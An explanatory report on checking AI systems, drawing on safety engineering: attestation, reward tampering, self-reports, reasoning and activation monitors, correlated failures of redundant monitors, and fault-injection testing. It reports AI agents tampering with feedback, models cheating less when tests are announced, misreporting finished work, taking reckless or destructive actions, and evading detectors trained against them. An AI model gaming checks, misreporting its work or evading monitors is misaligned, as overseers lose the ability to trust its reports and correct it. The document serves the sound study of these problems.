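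Authentication protects a reading only after the sensor has produced it. In an example from Weerakkody and colleagues, someone heats a temperature sensor locally, and the sensor reports a false temperature with a valid authentication code. Inspectors therefore also have to protect the sensor's surroundings or compare its readings with another measurement.

The IAEA sometimes considers sharing instruments with the plant's operator instead of installing its own. Slides from the agency list benefits including less burden on the operator and less radiation exposure for inspectors and technicians. Sharing also spreads the cost of buying and maintaining equipment, and another set of IAEA slides suggests it may be the only practical way for the agency to meet its efficiency goals.

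The first set of slides also gives reasons against sharing equipment. Sharing may cast doubt on the independence of the agency's conclusions and make it harder to ensure that the data are authentic. The operator may find the safeguards easier to defeat if it knows exactly how the equipment performs or has direct access to the data. Adding authentication to shared equipment could cost too much.

The operator's knowledge of the equipment is probably the hardest of these problems to fix. An inspector who suspects that a key has leaked can replace the key, but a detector that misses small quantities will keep missing them. Splitting the signal close to the sensor and signing the inspector's copy there would protect the data from that point on, but an operator who calibrates the sensor could still influence both copies.

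### Attesting an AI model

Proposals for AI mostly rely on trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how the processor measures the code and data inside such an area and signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This process, called attestation, can prove to an outsider that the expected program is running unmodified. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies it to guardrails, programs that restrict what an agent can do.

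*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses the same hardware to connect a safety test with later use of the model:

1. The protected area loads the model and the audit's code and data, runs the audit and produces a result.
2. It publishes a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the audit. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes.
3. When the provider puts the model into service, the protected area computes its hash again and stops if it doesn't match.
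4. With each response, the user receives a signed statement that links the model, the audit result, the prompt and the response.

This would catch a provider that submitted one model for audit and served another. It would also flag harmless changes, since compressing a model to run more cheaply gives it a new hash. Under the proposal, the protected area therefore does the compression and publishes a statement linking the old hash to the new one.

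*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests similar certificates for treaties. A country's chips could sign statements showing which code and data it had used to train a model. As with seals, these certificates cover only what the country has declared, so a secret computing cluster would produce none. Chips that block prohibited work could solve this problem, but making them tamper-proof raises major technical problems and serious trade-offs.

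Attesting a model in use is closer to practical than attesting how a developer trained it. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that within two to three years, providers could adapt existing technology to meet a requirement to attest their models' outputs. Google, for example, already rents out protected virtual machines, but its cloud service for Gemini does not offer customers this kind of attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that more research is needed before workloads on AI chips can be attested to the standard regulators need. It reports that NVIDIA's protected mode did not yet support jobs spread across several chips, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. NVIDIA had suggested it would add support in its next generation, so this limit may be out of date.

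The evidence also depends on parties outside the exchange. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* points out that this evidence is only as strong as the hardware, the list of approved measurements and trust in the chip's maker. A verifier with an outdated list might accept a version with a known flaw. If the maker's signing system is compromised, a false report can look genuine.

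Physical watermarking is harder to apply to a model's answers, because the model sees its whole input, including any secret signal. An evaluator could hide a random number in a file and ask an agent to report it. A correct answer would show that the agent had opened the file, but not that it had understood the rest or used it properly. Similarly, signatures can show that nobody has altered a log of an agent's actions, but an entry that was false when it was signed still has a valid signature.

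Attestation would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The same software controlled the engine during emissions tests and on the road, so its hash would have matched both times. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test also has the same hash in both cases. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated far less often when the prompt announced a benchmark. Protected hardware could have certified either rate as genuine.

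A certificate would still help an evaluator investigate such a difference, because it would rule out a swapped model or an edited score. To be useful for agents, it would also have to cover the standing instructions, the tools and the program around the model, since changing any of these can change how the model behaves.

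## Can an AI system's own reports serve as health readings?

AI agents often report on their own work, and these reports can be false even when they are signed. A coding agent may state that it has fixed a bug and that every test passes, and a busy user may read nothing else. How reliable such a statement is as a health reading depends partly on what the model's training rewarded.

### When training rewards the reading

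Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, and the reward usually comes from a reading, such as a test result or a user's rating. If the system raises the reading without doing the task, training strengthens that behaviour just as it strengthens good work.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in a simulated 3D world. An agent had to collect small apples worth one point each and then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth ten. The program stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push. After standard reinforcement learning, agents corrupted the feedback in 78% of episodes. They earned an average of 1.0 real points, compared with 14.8 for an agent that learned from the true score.

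Taking several measurements makes health readings harder to fake, but a system may be able to influence all of them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as a system manipulating multiple measurements to make a bad outcome look good. Its main example is a diamond in a vault, where three instruments check whether the vault contains something shiny, something hard and an object labelled "diamond". If a robber replaces the diamond with shiny glass, the hardness reading reveals the theft, but if something interferes with all three instruments, the readings agree and the vault looks secure.

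### A benchmark for tampered measurements

Roger and colleagues based a test for language models on the vault. A short program creates a vault with a diamond in it, and a protector and a robber each carry out a few commands. The model reads the program and judges whether the diamond is still there at the end.

The training examples come in two parts. In the trusted part, the programs are simple enough that the measurements always give the right answer. The programs in the untrusted part are harder, and in 10% of these, every measurement is positive even though the diamond is gone. A detection method may use the measurements from both parts, but not the right answers for the untrusted part, because a developer who suspected tampering wouldn't have them either. The method's score is the chance that it ranks a random genuine success above a random fake one.

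One method for detecting tampering uses cases where it only partly succeeds, leaving some measurements positive and others negative. Researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then trained a probe on its activations to distinguish these cases from trusted examples. Finally, they applied the probe to untrusted examples where every measurement was positive, to look for signs of similar tampering.

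The benchmark has four datasets. The ceiling in the table is the score of a model that learned from the right answers.

| Dataset | What the model has to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story really reach its profit target? | The conflict method did best but was far from perfect |
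| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | The conflict method beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Is a program right, or does it only pass its tests? | No method closed much of the gap between the baselines and the ceiling |

The paper says in one place that the four methods come close to the ceiling on the diamond dataset, and in another that they don't. The function dataset, which is the closest to ordinary software work, gave the worst results. One example is a program that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, so the test results alone can't distinguish it from a correct program. Roger and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the models' poor predictions of the test results.

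The researchers created all these discrepancies themselves instead of training an AI to tamper. Since then, auditors have begun looking for similar signs inside models that people use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its activations represented these actions as transgressive while it took them. So the benchmark's premise, that a model's internals can contain information its measurements leave out, seems to hold in at least some real cases. But an auditor of a real model has no complete record of the tampering that occurred, so nobody can calculate what share of it the audit misses.

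### Separating an action from its own feedback

Developers can also try to remove the incentive to tamper. Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval, in which the agent learns from a supervisor's ratings of how good an action would be, including its later consequences. At each step the agent picks two actions independently of each other. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, called the query. Only the rating of the query changes the agent's future behaviour.

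Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. If the agent gets a rating for the action it has just taken, tampering earns 10 and working earns 1, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the ratings are as follows:

| Action carried out | Rating if the query is "work" | Rating if the query is "tamper" |
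|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |
| Average, if the agent does each half the time | 6 | 5 |

Working now comes out ahead by 1, which is the true difference. Tampering still inflates the ratings, but it inflates them equally for both queries:

average rating of a query = true rating + average inflation

The inflation is the same for every query, so on average it gives the agent no reason to prefer tampering.

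Uesato and colleagues tried this in the apple world with two learning algorithms, policy gradients and Q-learning.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average real points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, standard method | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
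| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True score | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval. An agent that learns only from the rating of its current step gains nothing by seeking out the blocks, and these agents disturbed blocks only when they came across them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining disturbance. The 6% figure for the agent that learned from the true score suggests that some disturbance was accidental.

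The guarantee assumes that tampering inflates every rating equally. It fails if an action raises its own rating more than other ratings, for example if an assistant persuades its supervisor that persuasion is good. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. The supervisor they used was also a program that had learned from the true score, whereas a person would have to judge actions that the agent never took. Decoupled approval can therefore reduce one incentive during training, but somebody still has to check the finished system's reports.

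### Statements about finished work

Anthropic tests whether its models report failures in coding work. The June 2026 version used records of coding sessions from earlier training runs. In each session, something had clearly gone wrong, such as a failing test or a missing feature. Anthropic inserted each record into a new model's context as if the session had just ended, then asked the model for a summary. Some requests were neutral, while others praised the work first. A summary counted as dishonest if it didn't mention the failure.

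Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, and Mythos 5's rate was slightly higher but much lower than those of the other versions. In September, Anthropic reported that, on a different test, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

These rates don't show how often ordinary summaries mislead people. Anthropic deliberately chose sessions where the original model had misled the user, which probably raises the rates. The sessions were also shorter than real ones with similar failures, which may lower the rates. The model was summarising another model's work, so the test shows whether a model will report a visible failure but gives little evidence of whether it hides its own. Anthropic expects the test to predict how models compare in real use.

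A separate test used 500 prompts that asked for something the model had no tool to do, such as running code or reading a file. The correct response was to say that the tool was unavailable. Opus 4.8 avoided inventing a result in 95% of cases, and Mythos 5 in 87%. Newer models do not always report more reliably, even when they are more capable. In Anthropic's own use, Mythos 5 once reported a software release as healthy without checking it enough, and another time said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not.

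A report can also be accurate and still leave the reader with the wrong impression. In one Anthropic test, a program calculated the average age of 42 users but counted two missing ages as zero, which gave an average of 35.24 instead of 37. Opus 4.8 found the flaw, corrected it and explained the change. Mythos 5 also found it and mentioned that the zeros lowered the figures, but it called the zeros a convention and kept them. Someone skimming Mythos 5's report might well use the wrong average.

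### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI described a method it calls confessions, which trains a model to write a separate report on its own conduct after finishing a task. The model is rewarded for an honest report separately from the task. A model that cheated successfully can therefore keep its task reward and earn another for admitting it, whereas it would lose by admitting it if a single reward covered both.

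The method still needs a grader that can tell whether the confession is honest. If the grader also misses the cheating, it will reward a report that denies any cheating took place. Training can therefore cover only the kinds of misconduct the grader can find, and developers have to test whether the honesty carries over to other kinds. A confession also can't include mistakes the model hasn't detected. An agent that misunderstood its instructions may honestly report that it followed them.

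Anthropic's June tests show that a model's admissions can depend heavily on how it is asked. Models solved problems using the company's internal data, and loose access permissions sometimes exposed the answers. In sessions where a model had seen a leaked answer, only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 ever volunteered that the environment had exposed it. Even when the instructions explicitly asked for such reports, Mythos 5 left the leak out about 25% of the time. But when a follow-up message asked specifically about leaked information, the models admitted it in the vast majority of cases.

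By analogy with diagnostic coverage, the explicit instruction had about 75% coverage of this one fault in Mythos 5. The follow-up question had higher coverage, but an evaluator has to think of the particular fault before asking it. When the instructions described using leaked information as cheating, every Claude model became less likely to mention doing so in its explanation, so an evaluator who wants admissions should probably describe the conduct neutrally.

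### Written reasoning

A reasoning model's intermediate steps can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, or a mistake that its final answer omits. They are useful evidence because the model writes them mainly to solve the task, not to report on itself. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI concluded after the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face's systems that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier. This is the company's own judgement about a monitor that was not running at the time, but it suggests that the written reasoning contained evidence of the breach.

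Written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring if the model can do the same work without it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The reasoning that models do write out may also be harder to follow, since Anthropic described Mythos 5's as denser and more full of jargon than that of earlier models. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

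Relying on an AI system's own reports is riskiest when there is little other evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Models can sometimes influence what these monitors see, and Anthropic took Mythos 5.1's ability to control its written reasoning as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

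### Internal activity turned into text

If a model solves more of a problem without writing anything down, a monitor has to look at its activations instead. The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic uses to look for unspoken awareness of tests can also reveal other things. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model under study:

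1. The first copy receives the activations at one point in a text and writes a description of them.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activations.
3. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

Descriptions of a model's activations can reveal what its answers leave out. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and that the descriptions of its activations referred to avoiding detection. The descriptions also helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. The second case is particularly good evidence that the method is useful, because researchers could examine the data directly.

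The training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description could contain false statements and still succeed if it gives the second copy enough information for the reconstruction. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a forum post, reports that Anthropic found most of the claims in the descriptions implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that descriptions became more informative as training went on, and that automated auditors with the tool did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

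These findings are compatible if the descriptions often get details wrong but tend to return to the right subject. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, recommends treating even a repeated theme as a hypothesis until separate evidence supports it. Anthropic provided such evidence in a few examples by editing a description and showing that this changed the model's output.

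Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on deployed models are already based on tools like these, but Lindsey explains that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also require access to the model. Henry notes that after the July breach, METR investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

### Training against a monitor

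If training penalizes a model whenever a monitor detects cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating in ways the monitor misses. Training doesn't distinguish between the two, because both earn the same reward.

Uesato and colleagues saw this happen in the apple world. They trained a detector on examples of tampering and tested it on an agent that had never encountered it. The detector caught all of that agent's tampering. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for triggering the detector, and ended the episode whenever the detector's estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The new agent tampered in 84% of episodes. The detector caught the tampering in 38% of all episodes and missed it in 46%, so the share of tampering it caught fell from 100% to about 45%.

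The same penalty worked better for an agent that learned from the true score. That agent's tampering rate fell from 6% to 2%, probably because it had nothing to gain by corrupting the blocks. Training against a monitor may therefore be less risky when the model has little incentive to evade it. But a developer can't easily tell the two cases apart, because the number of alarms falls in both.

The same problem could affect written reasoning. If training penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may stop mentioning it but continue to cheat. Descriptions of the model's activations could also become less reliable, because training changes the activations even though the model does not write the descriptions as part of its answer. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions would make them less useful for audits.

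Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system, but not as a source of reward. This keeps the detector's result out of training only if developers don't retrain until a model passes. If each training run has a 5% chance of producing a model that tampers without being caught, the chance of getting at least one such model in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A developer that rejects a model should therefore find out why it tampered before trying again.

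### Using reports without relying on them

The strongest argument for self-reports is that they help people decide what to check. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 jobs, and 100 of them contain a hidden fault. It reports 75 of the faults, in line with Mythos 5's rate for leaked answers, and wrongly reports a fault in 18 (2%) of the 900 sound jobs. A reviewer who checks only the 93 reported jobs finds three-quarters of the faults with less than a tenth of the work of checking all 1,000.

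A clean report also lowers the chance of a fault, from 10% to 2.8%, since 25 of the 907 jobs without a reported fault contain one. That risk might be acceptable for a draft web page, but probably not for a change to a hospital's dosing software.

The calculation holds only as long as the agent keeps reporting 75% of its faults. Training can change that rate, and reviewers can't tell from the models' own statements whether it has. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about the model's circumstances, its answers often included the caveat that they might be positive only because of its training. A reviewer who checks only the jobs where the agent reports a fault will never find the faults it leaves out.

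In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) argues that safeguards can never be completely sound if they rely on a model's statements, its written reasoning or probes for concepts that people have defined in words. The model computes with numbers, and translating them into language may lose or distort something. Mickens therefore wants some safeguards that don't read the model's language, such as isolating the model and restricting which parts of a computer system its output can affect. Few engineering tests are completely sound, so self-reports can still be useful, but the argument is a good reason not to make them the only safeguard.

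A reviewer can estimate how many faults the agent leaves out of its reports by also checking a random sample of the clean ones. In the example, 200 checks would find five or six faults on average. The checks have to use evidence that the agent didn't write, such as a fresh run of the tests on another machine or an external record of its actions. The reviewer should repeat the checks whenever the model changes, even to a more capable one, because Mythos 5 left failures out of its summaries slightly more often than the less capable Opus 4.8.

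## How independent must a monitor be, and who checks it?

A separate monitor means people don't have to rely on a system's own reports, but the monitor can also fail, possibly for the same reason as the system. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once.

A monitor is independent, in the strict sense, if the monitored system cannot change its inputs, operation or records. Many monitors are separate in only some respects.

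| What the monitor shares | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Power or hardware | One fault stops both | A watchdog that runs on the processor's own clock |
| Inputs | One false reading misleads both | The three levels of an engine controller, which all read the same pedal sensors |
| Design | Both make the same mistake | Two computers that run copies of one program |
| Organisation | The same people build, test and excuse both | A car's emissions monitor, which the carmaker programs |

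A monitor that is separate from the monitored system in one respect can still be undermined by what they share in another. For example, a monitor built by another company and running on its own computer is of little use if its only input is a log that the monitored system can edit.

### How much a shared cause costs

The usual way to put a number on shared causes is the beta-factor model, which dates from 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define β as the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the other channels. Take two identical channels, either of which can bring the plant to a safe state, with a perfect proof test after every interval T. The average probability that neither works is

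PFDavg ≈ [(1 − β) × λDU × T]² / 3 + β × λDU × T / 2

where λDU is each channel's rate of dangerous undetected failures. The first term covers separate failures. At time t after a test, the chance that both channels have failed separately grows with t², and the average of t² over the interval is a third of its final value. The second term is the one-channel formula again, because a shared failure disables both channels at once.

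Suppose each channel has 2×10⁻⁷ undetected failures per hour and is tested yearly, like the device in the one-channel example. That device had an average probability of failure of 8.8×10⁻⁴.

| β | Two channels together | Improvement over one channel | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0×10⁻⁶ | about 860 times | better than SIL 4 requires |
| 5% | 4.5×10⁻⁵ | 20 times | SIL 4 |
| 10% | 8.8×10⁻⁵ | 10 times | SIL 4 |
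| 15% | 1.3×10⁻⁴ | 7 times | SIL 3 |
| 20% | 1.8×10⁻⁴ | 5 times | SIL 3 |

With a β of 10%, shared failures contribute about a hundred times as much as separate ones. The second channel then improves reliability by a factor close to 1/β, or about tenfold. A third channel would add almost nothing, since it reduces only the contribution from separate failures. The model is pessimistic here, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel, and in practice some may survive.

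A monitored system that can influence its monitors is also a shared cause of failure. If two monitors read the same log and the system can edit it, a false entry affects both (β = 100%), so the second monitor adds no protection against it.

### Shared failures in the field

Designers often get β from a checklist in IEC 61508, which gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues compared such assumptions with experience in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications with staff from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and counted how many hidden dangerous failures had occurred together.

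| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in shared events | New β | Earlier β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

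All the new values are above the checklist's maximum of 10%. Two channels that a designer placed in the SIL 4 range by assuming 5% would fall in the SIL 3 range at 15%. SINTEF later used the study to update the standard values in its data handbook (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*).

The new figures are still rough. Level transmitters, for example, had 54 hidden failures, of which 13 came from three shared events, including nine from a single event. The same data give a β of 13%, 18% or 24%, depending on the formula. Some installations had no shared failures in certain types of equipment, while others had very many.

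Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor that spreads it. A wrong calibration is a root cause, and having one technician calibrate every transmitter on a vessel is a coupling factor. In one of their cases, several shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. They all drew power from a hydraulic unit that had just been overhauled and probably had air left in its lines. Because the valves were separate devices, anyone counting them would have overestimated the plant's protection.

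Using different kinds of device can remove a coupling factor, but technicians who look after many types of equipment know each one less well and may make more mistakes. Hauge and colleagues think using different kinds is still worthwhile for measuring liquid levels where the density changes, the condition that made the transmitter at Texas City give a wrong reading. They expect less benefit for valves and pressure transmitters.

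### Separately written programs

Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so some engineers use N-version programming, in which several teams write the program separately and the output is chosen by vote. Reliability calculations for this method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs were to decide whether radar echoes justified launching an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

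Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. Such shared failures actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

Programs from both universities shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the rounding that the specification required. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute both mistakes to gaps in the programmers' mathematics, not to the specification. They caution that the result concerns one fairly small program, and that N-version programming may still help, though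 less than the theory predicted. Supporters of the technique still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of misstating what it had done.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models, running in five agent programs, with three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

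Using a different language or agent did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Of 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common fault was again geometrical. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle.

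Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting is useful. They formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority result. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

One very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for much of the fall in the average. The other 47 averaged 173 failures, so the improvement over a typical program is smaller. The groups that did fail averaged 416 failures, and the worst had 419, so nearly all of them must have failed on much the same inputs. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but left the shared ones, as the beta-factor model would predict.

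### Shared errors among language models

A developer who uses one language model to check another similarly assumes that the two models' errors are independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption with multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.9% of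 cases, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Part of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The agreement is still a problem for anyone relying on a reviewer, because a tempting answer misleads the reviewer too. Suppose a reviewing model is right 90% of the time overall and approves an answer only if it matches its own. If its errors were independent of those of the model under review, and each question had three wrong options, it would approve about 3% of that model's wrong answers. If it instead failed on half of the questions that model gets wrong, and picked the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it would approve 30%.

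Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and took the majority answer, which was right 84.3% of the time. The best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but that answer loses the vote when the other models agree on a wrong one. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on about 98% of questions.

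Developers could try to choose models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a measurement that would identify them:

1. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts.
2. For each pair of models, they compressed the replies separately and then joined together. If the joined text compresses unusually well, the replies share patterns.
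3. They repeated this with the characters shuffled and used the result to remove the effect of simply using the same characters equally often.
4. They compared the remaining difference with how often the two models gave the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, after correcting for the answers that attract most models.

Shared failure, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Similarity in meaning did not predict shared failure, as the corresponding averages were 0.141 and 0.139. The relationship with pattern similarity is modest, and on six of the ten benchmarks, taken individually, it could have been due to chance. Even the pairs with the least similar patterns shared more failures than expected by chance.

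All these studies used questions with known answers or ratings of job applications. Models that monitor an agent's actions may share more or fewer errors than the models in these studies did, so a developer needs to measure shared errors on the monitoring task itself.

### Units that test each other

Monitors that can fail might still be able to check one another. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) works out when this is possible. In its model, each test reports the tested unit as sound (0) or faulty (1). A sound tester always returns the correct result, but a faulty one may return either, whatever the condition of the unit it tests. An analyst must identify the faulty units from all the results, knowing only that there are at most t of them.

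Two units that test each other are not enough to locate even one fault. If A and B each report the other as faulty, either could be the faulty one. The two angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX had the same limitation, since a disagreement between them could not show which was wrong.

With three units in a ring, the analyst can always locate a single fault.

| Faulty unit | A's test of B | B's test of C | C's test of A |
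|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

No set of results fits more than one row. The analyst looks for a unit that passed when another unit tested it and that returned 1 for the next unit. That next unit is faulty. Suppose B returns 0 for C, and C returns 1 for A. If C were faulty, B would also have to be faulty to have passed it, which would make two faults. C is therefore sound, and its result for A is correct.

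To locate up to t faults from one round of tests, a system needs

n ≥ 2t + 1

units, and at least t others must test each unit. With only 2t units, half could be faulty. Each half could then pass its own members and fail all the others, and the results would look the same whichever half was faulty. Two faults therefore require five units and ten tests. Preparata and colleagues also describe a cheaper procedure. Five units in a ring, with only five tests, always allow the analyst to find at least one of two faulty units, replace it and test again.

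The proof assumes that a sound tester always detects a fault, but this can fail if the faulty unit recognises the test. Suppose A is faulty but recognises C's test and behaves correctly during it. C then returns 0 for A, and B correctly returns 0 for C. If A returns 1 for B, the results are 1, 0, 0, which match the row for a faulty B. The analyst would replace a sound unit and keep the faulty one. If A returns 0 instead, all three units seem sound. Adding testers won't correct this if A recognises their tests too.

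Assuming at most t faults also means assuming that no shared cause makes more than t units faulty at once. If three monitors are copies of one model and the model has a flaw, all three are faulty at once and may well pass each other. In the proof, a ring of units that all pass one another is either entirely sound or entirely faulty, and only the limit on the number of faults rules out that they are all faulty.

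The analyst in this model sees every result. Monitors that must reach a joint decision by exchanging messages face a harder problem, because a faulty one can send different messages to different recipients. For example, three controllers must agree whether to close a valve, and C sends "close" to A and "leave open" to B. When B tells A what it received, A can't tell whether C sent conflicting messages or B altered the one it got. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease prove that the sound participants can be certain of agreeing only if they are more than two-thirds of the total.

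Tolerating t such faults therefore takes 3t + 1 participants. A single fault takes four, while the testing model needs only three to locate one. Pease, Shostak and Lamport had established the 3t + 1 bound earlier, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. With digital signatures, 2t + 1 participants are enough. B could then forward C's signed message, and A would see that C had signed two contradictory messages.

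### Testing a monitor with known faults

The people responsible for a monitor can test it directly by inserting known faults into its input. For a monitor that reads records of an AI agent's actions, a test could go as follows:

1. A separate team prepares records of known misbehaviour, along with harmless ones that look similar.
2. At random times, the team inserts them among the live records.
3. It counts how many bad records the monitor reports and how many harmless ones it flags by mistake.
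4. It checks that each alarm reached the person who would have to act, and tells that person it was a test.
5. It removes the test records and confirms that the monitor is reading live data again.

Where the team inserts the fault matters, as it did for the gas detector with blocked ports. If the team hands a test record directly to the monitor, the test doesn't show whether the monitor receives all of the agent's real records.

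Inserted faults serve as a proof test of the monitor that the team can run far more often than once a year. If a monitor fails at a rate of 2×10⁻⁷ per hour, testing it hourly instead of yearly reduces the average chance that it has failed unnoticed from 8.8×10⁻⁴ to 1×10⁻⁷. Repair time then matters more than detection time. The improvement applies only to failures that the inserted records reveal.

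Inserted faults also show how often a working monitor misses something. By the rule of thumb for spot checks, a monitor that catches all of 300 inserted faults probably misses fewer than 1% of faults like those. The result gives little information about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to insert.

The same records can measure how independent two monitors are, which is more useful than knowing that their models come from different companies. Suppose a team inserts 1,000 faults and each monitor misses 50. If the misses were independent, both monitors would miss the same fault only two or three times, or about 0.25% of the time. If they both miss the same 20 faults, the pair misses 2%, and adding the second monitor has reduced misses by a factor of 2.5 instead of 20.

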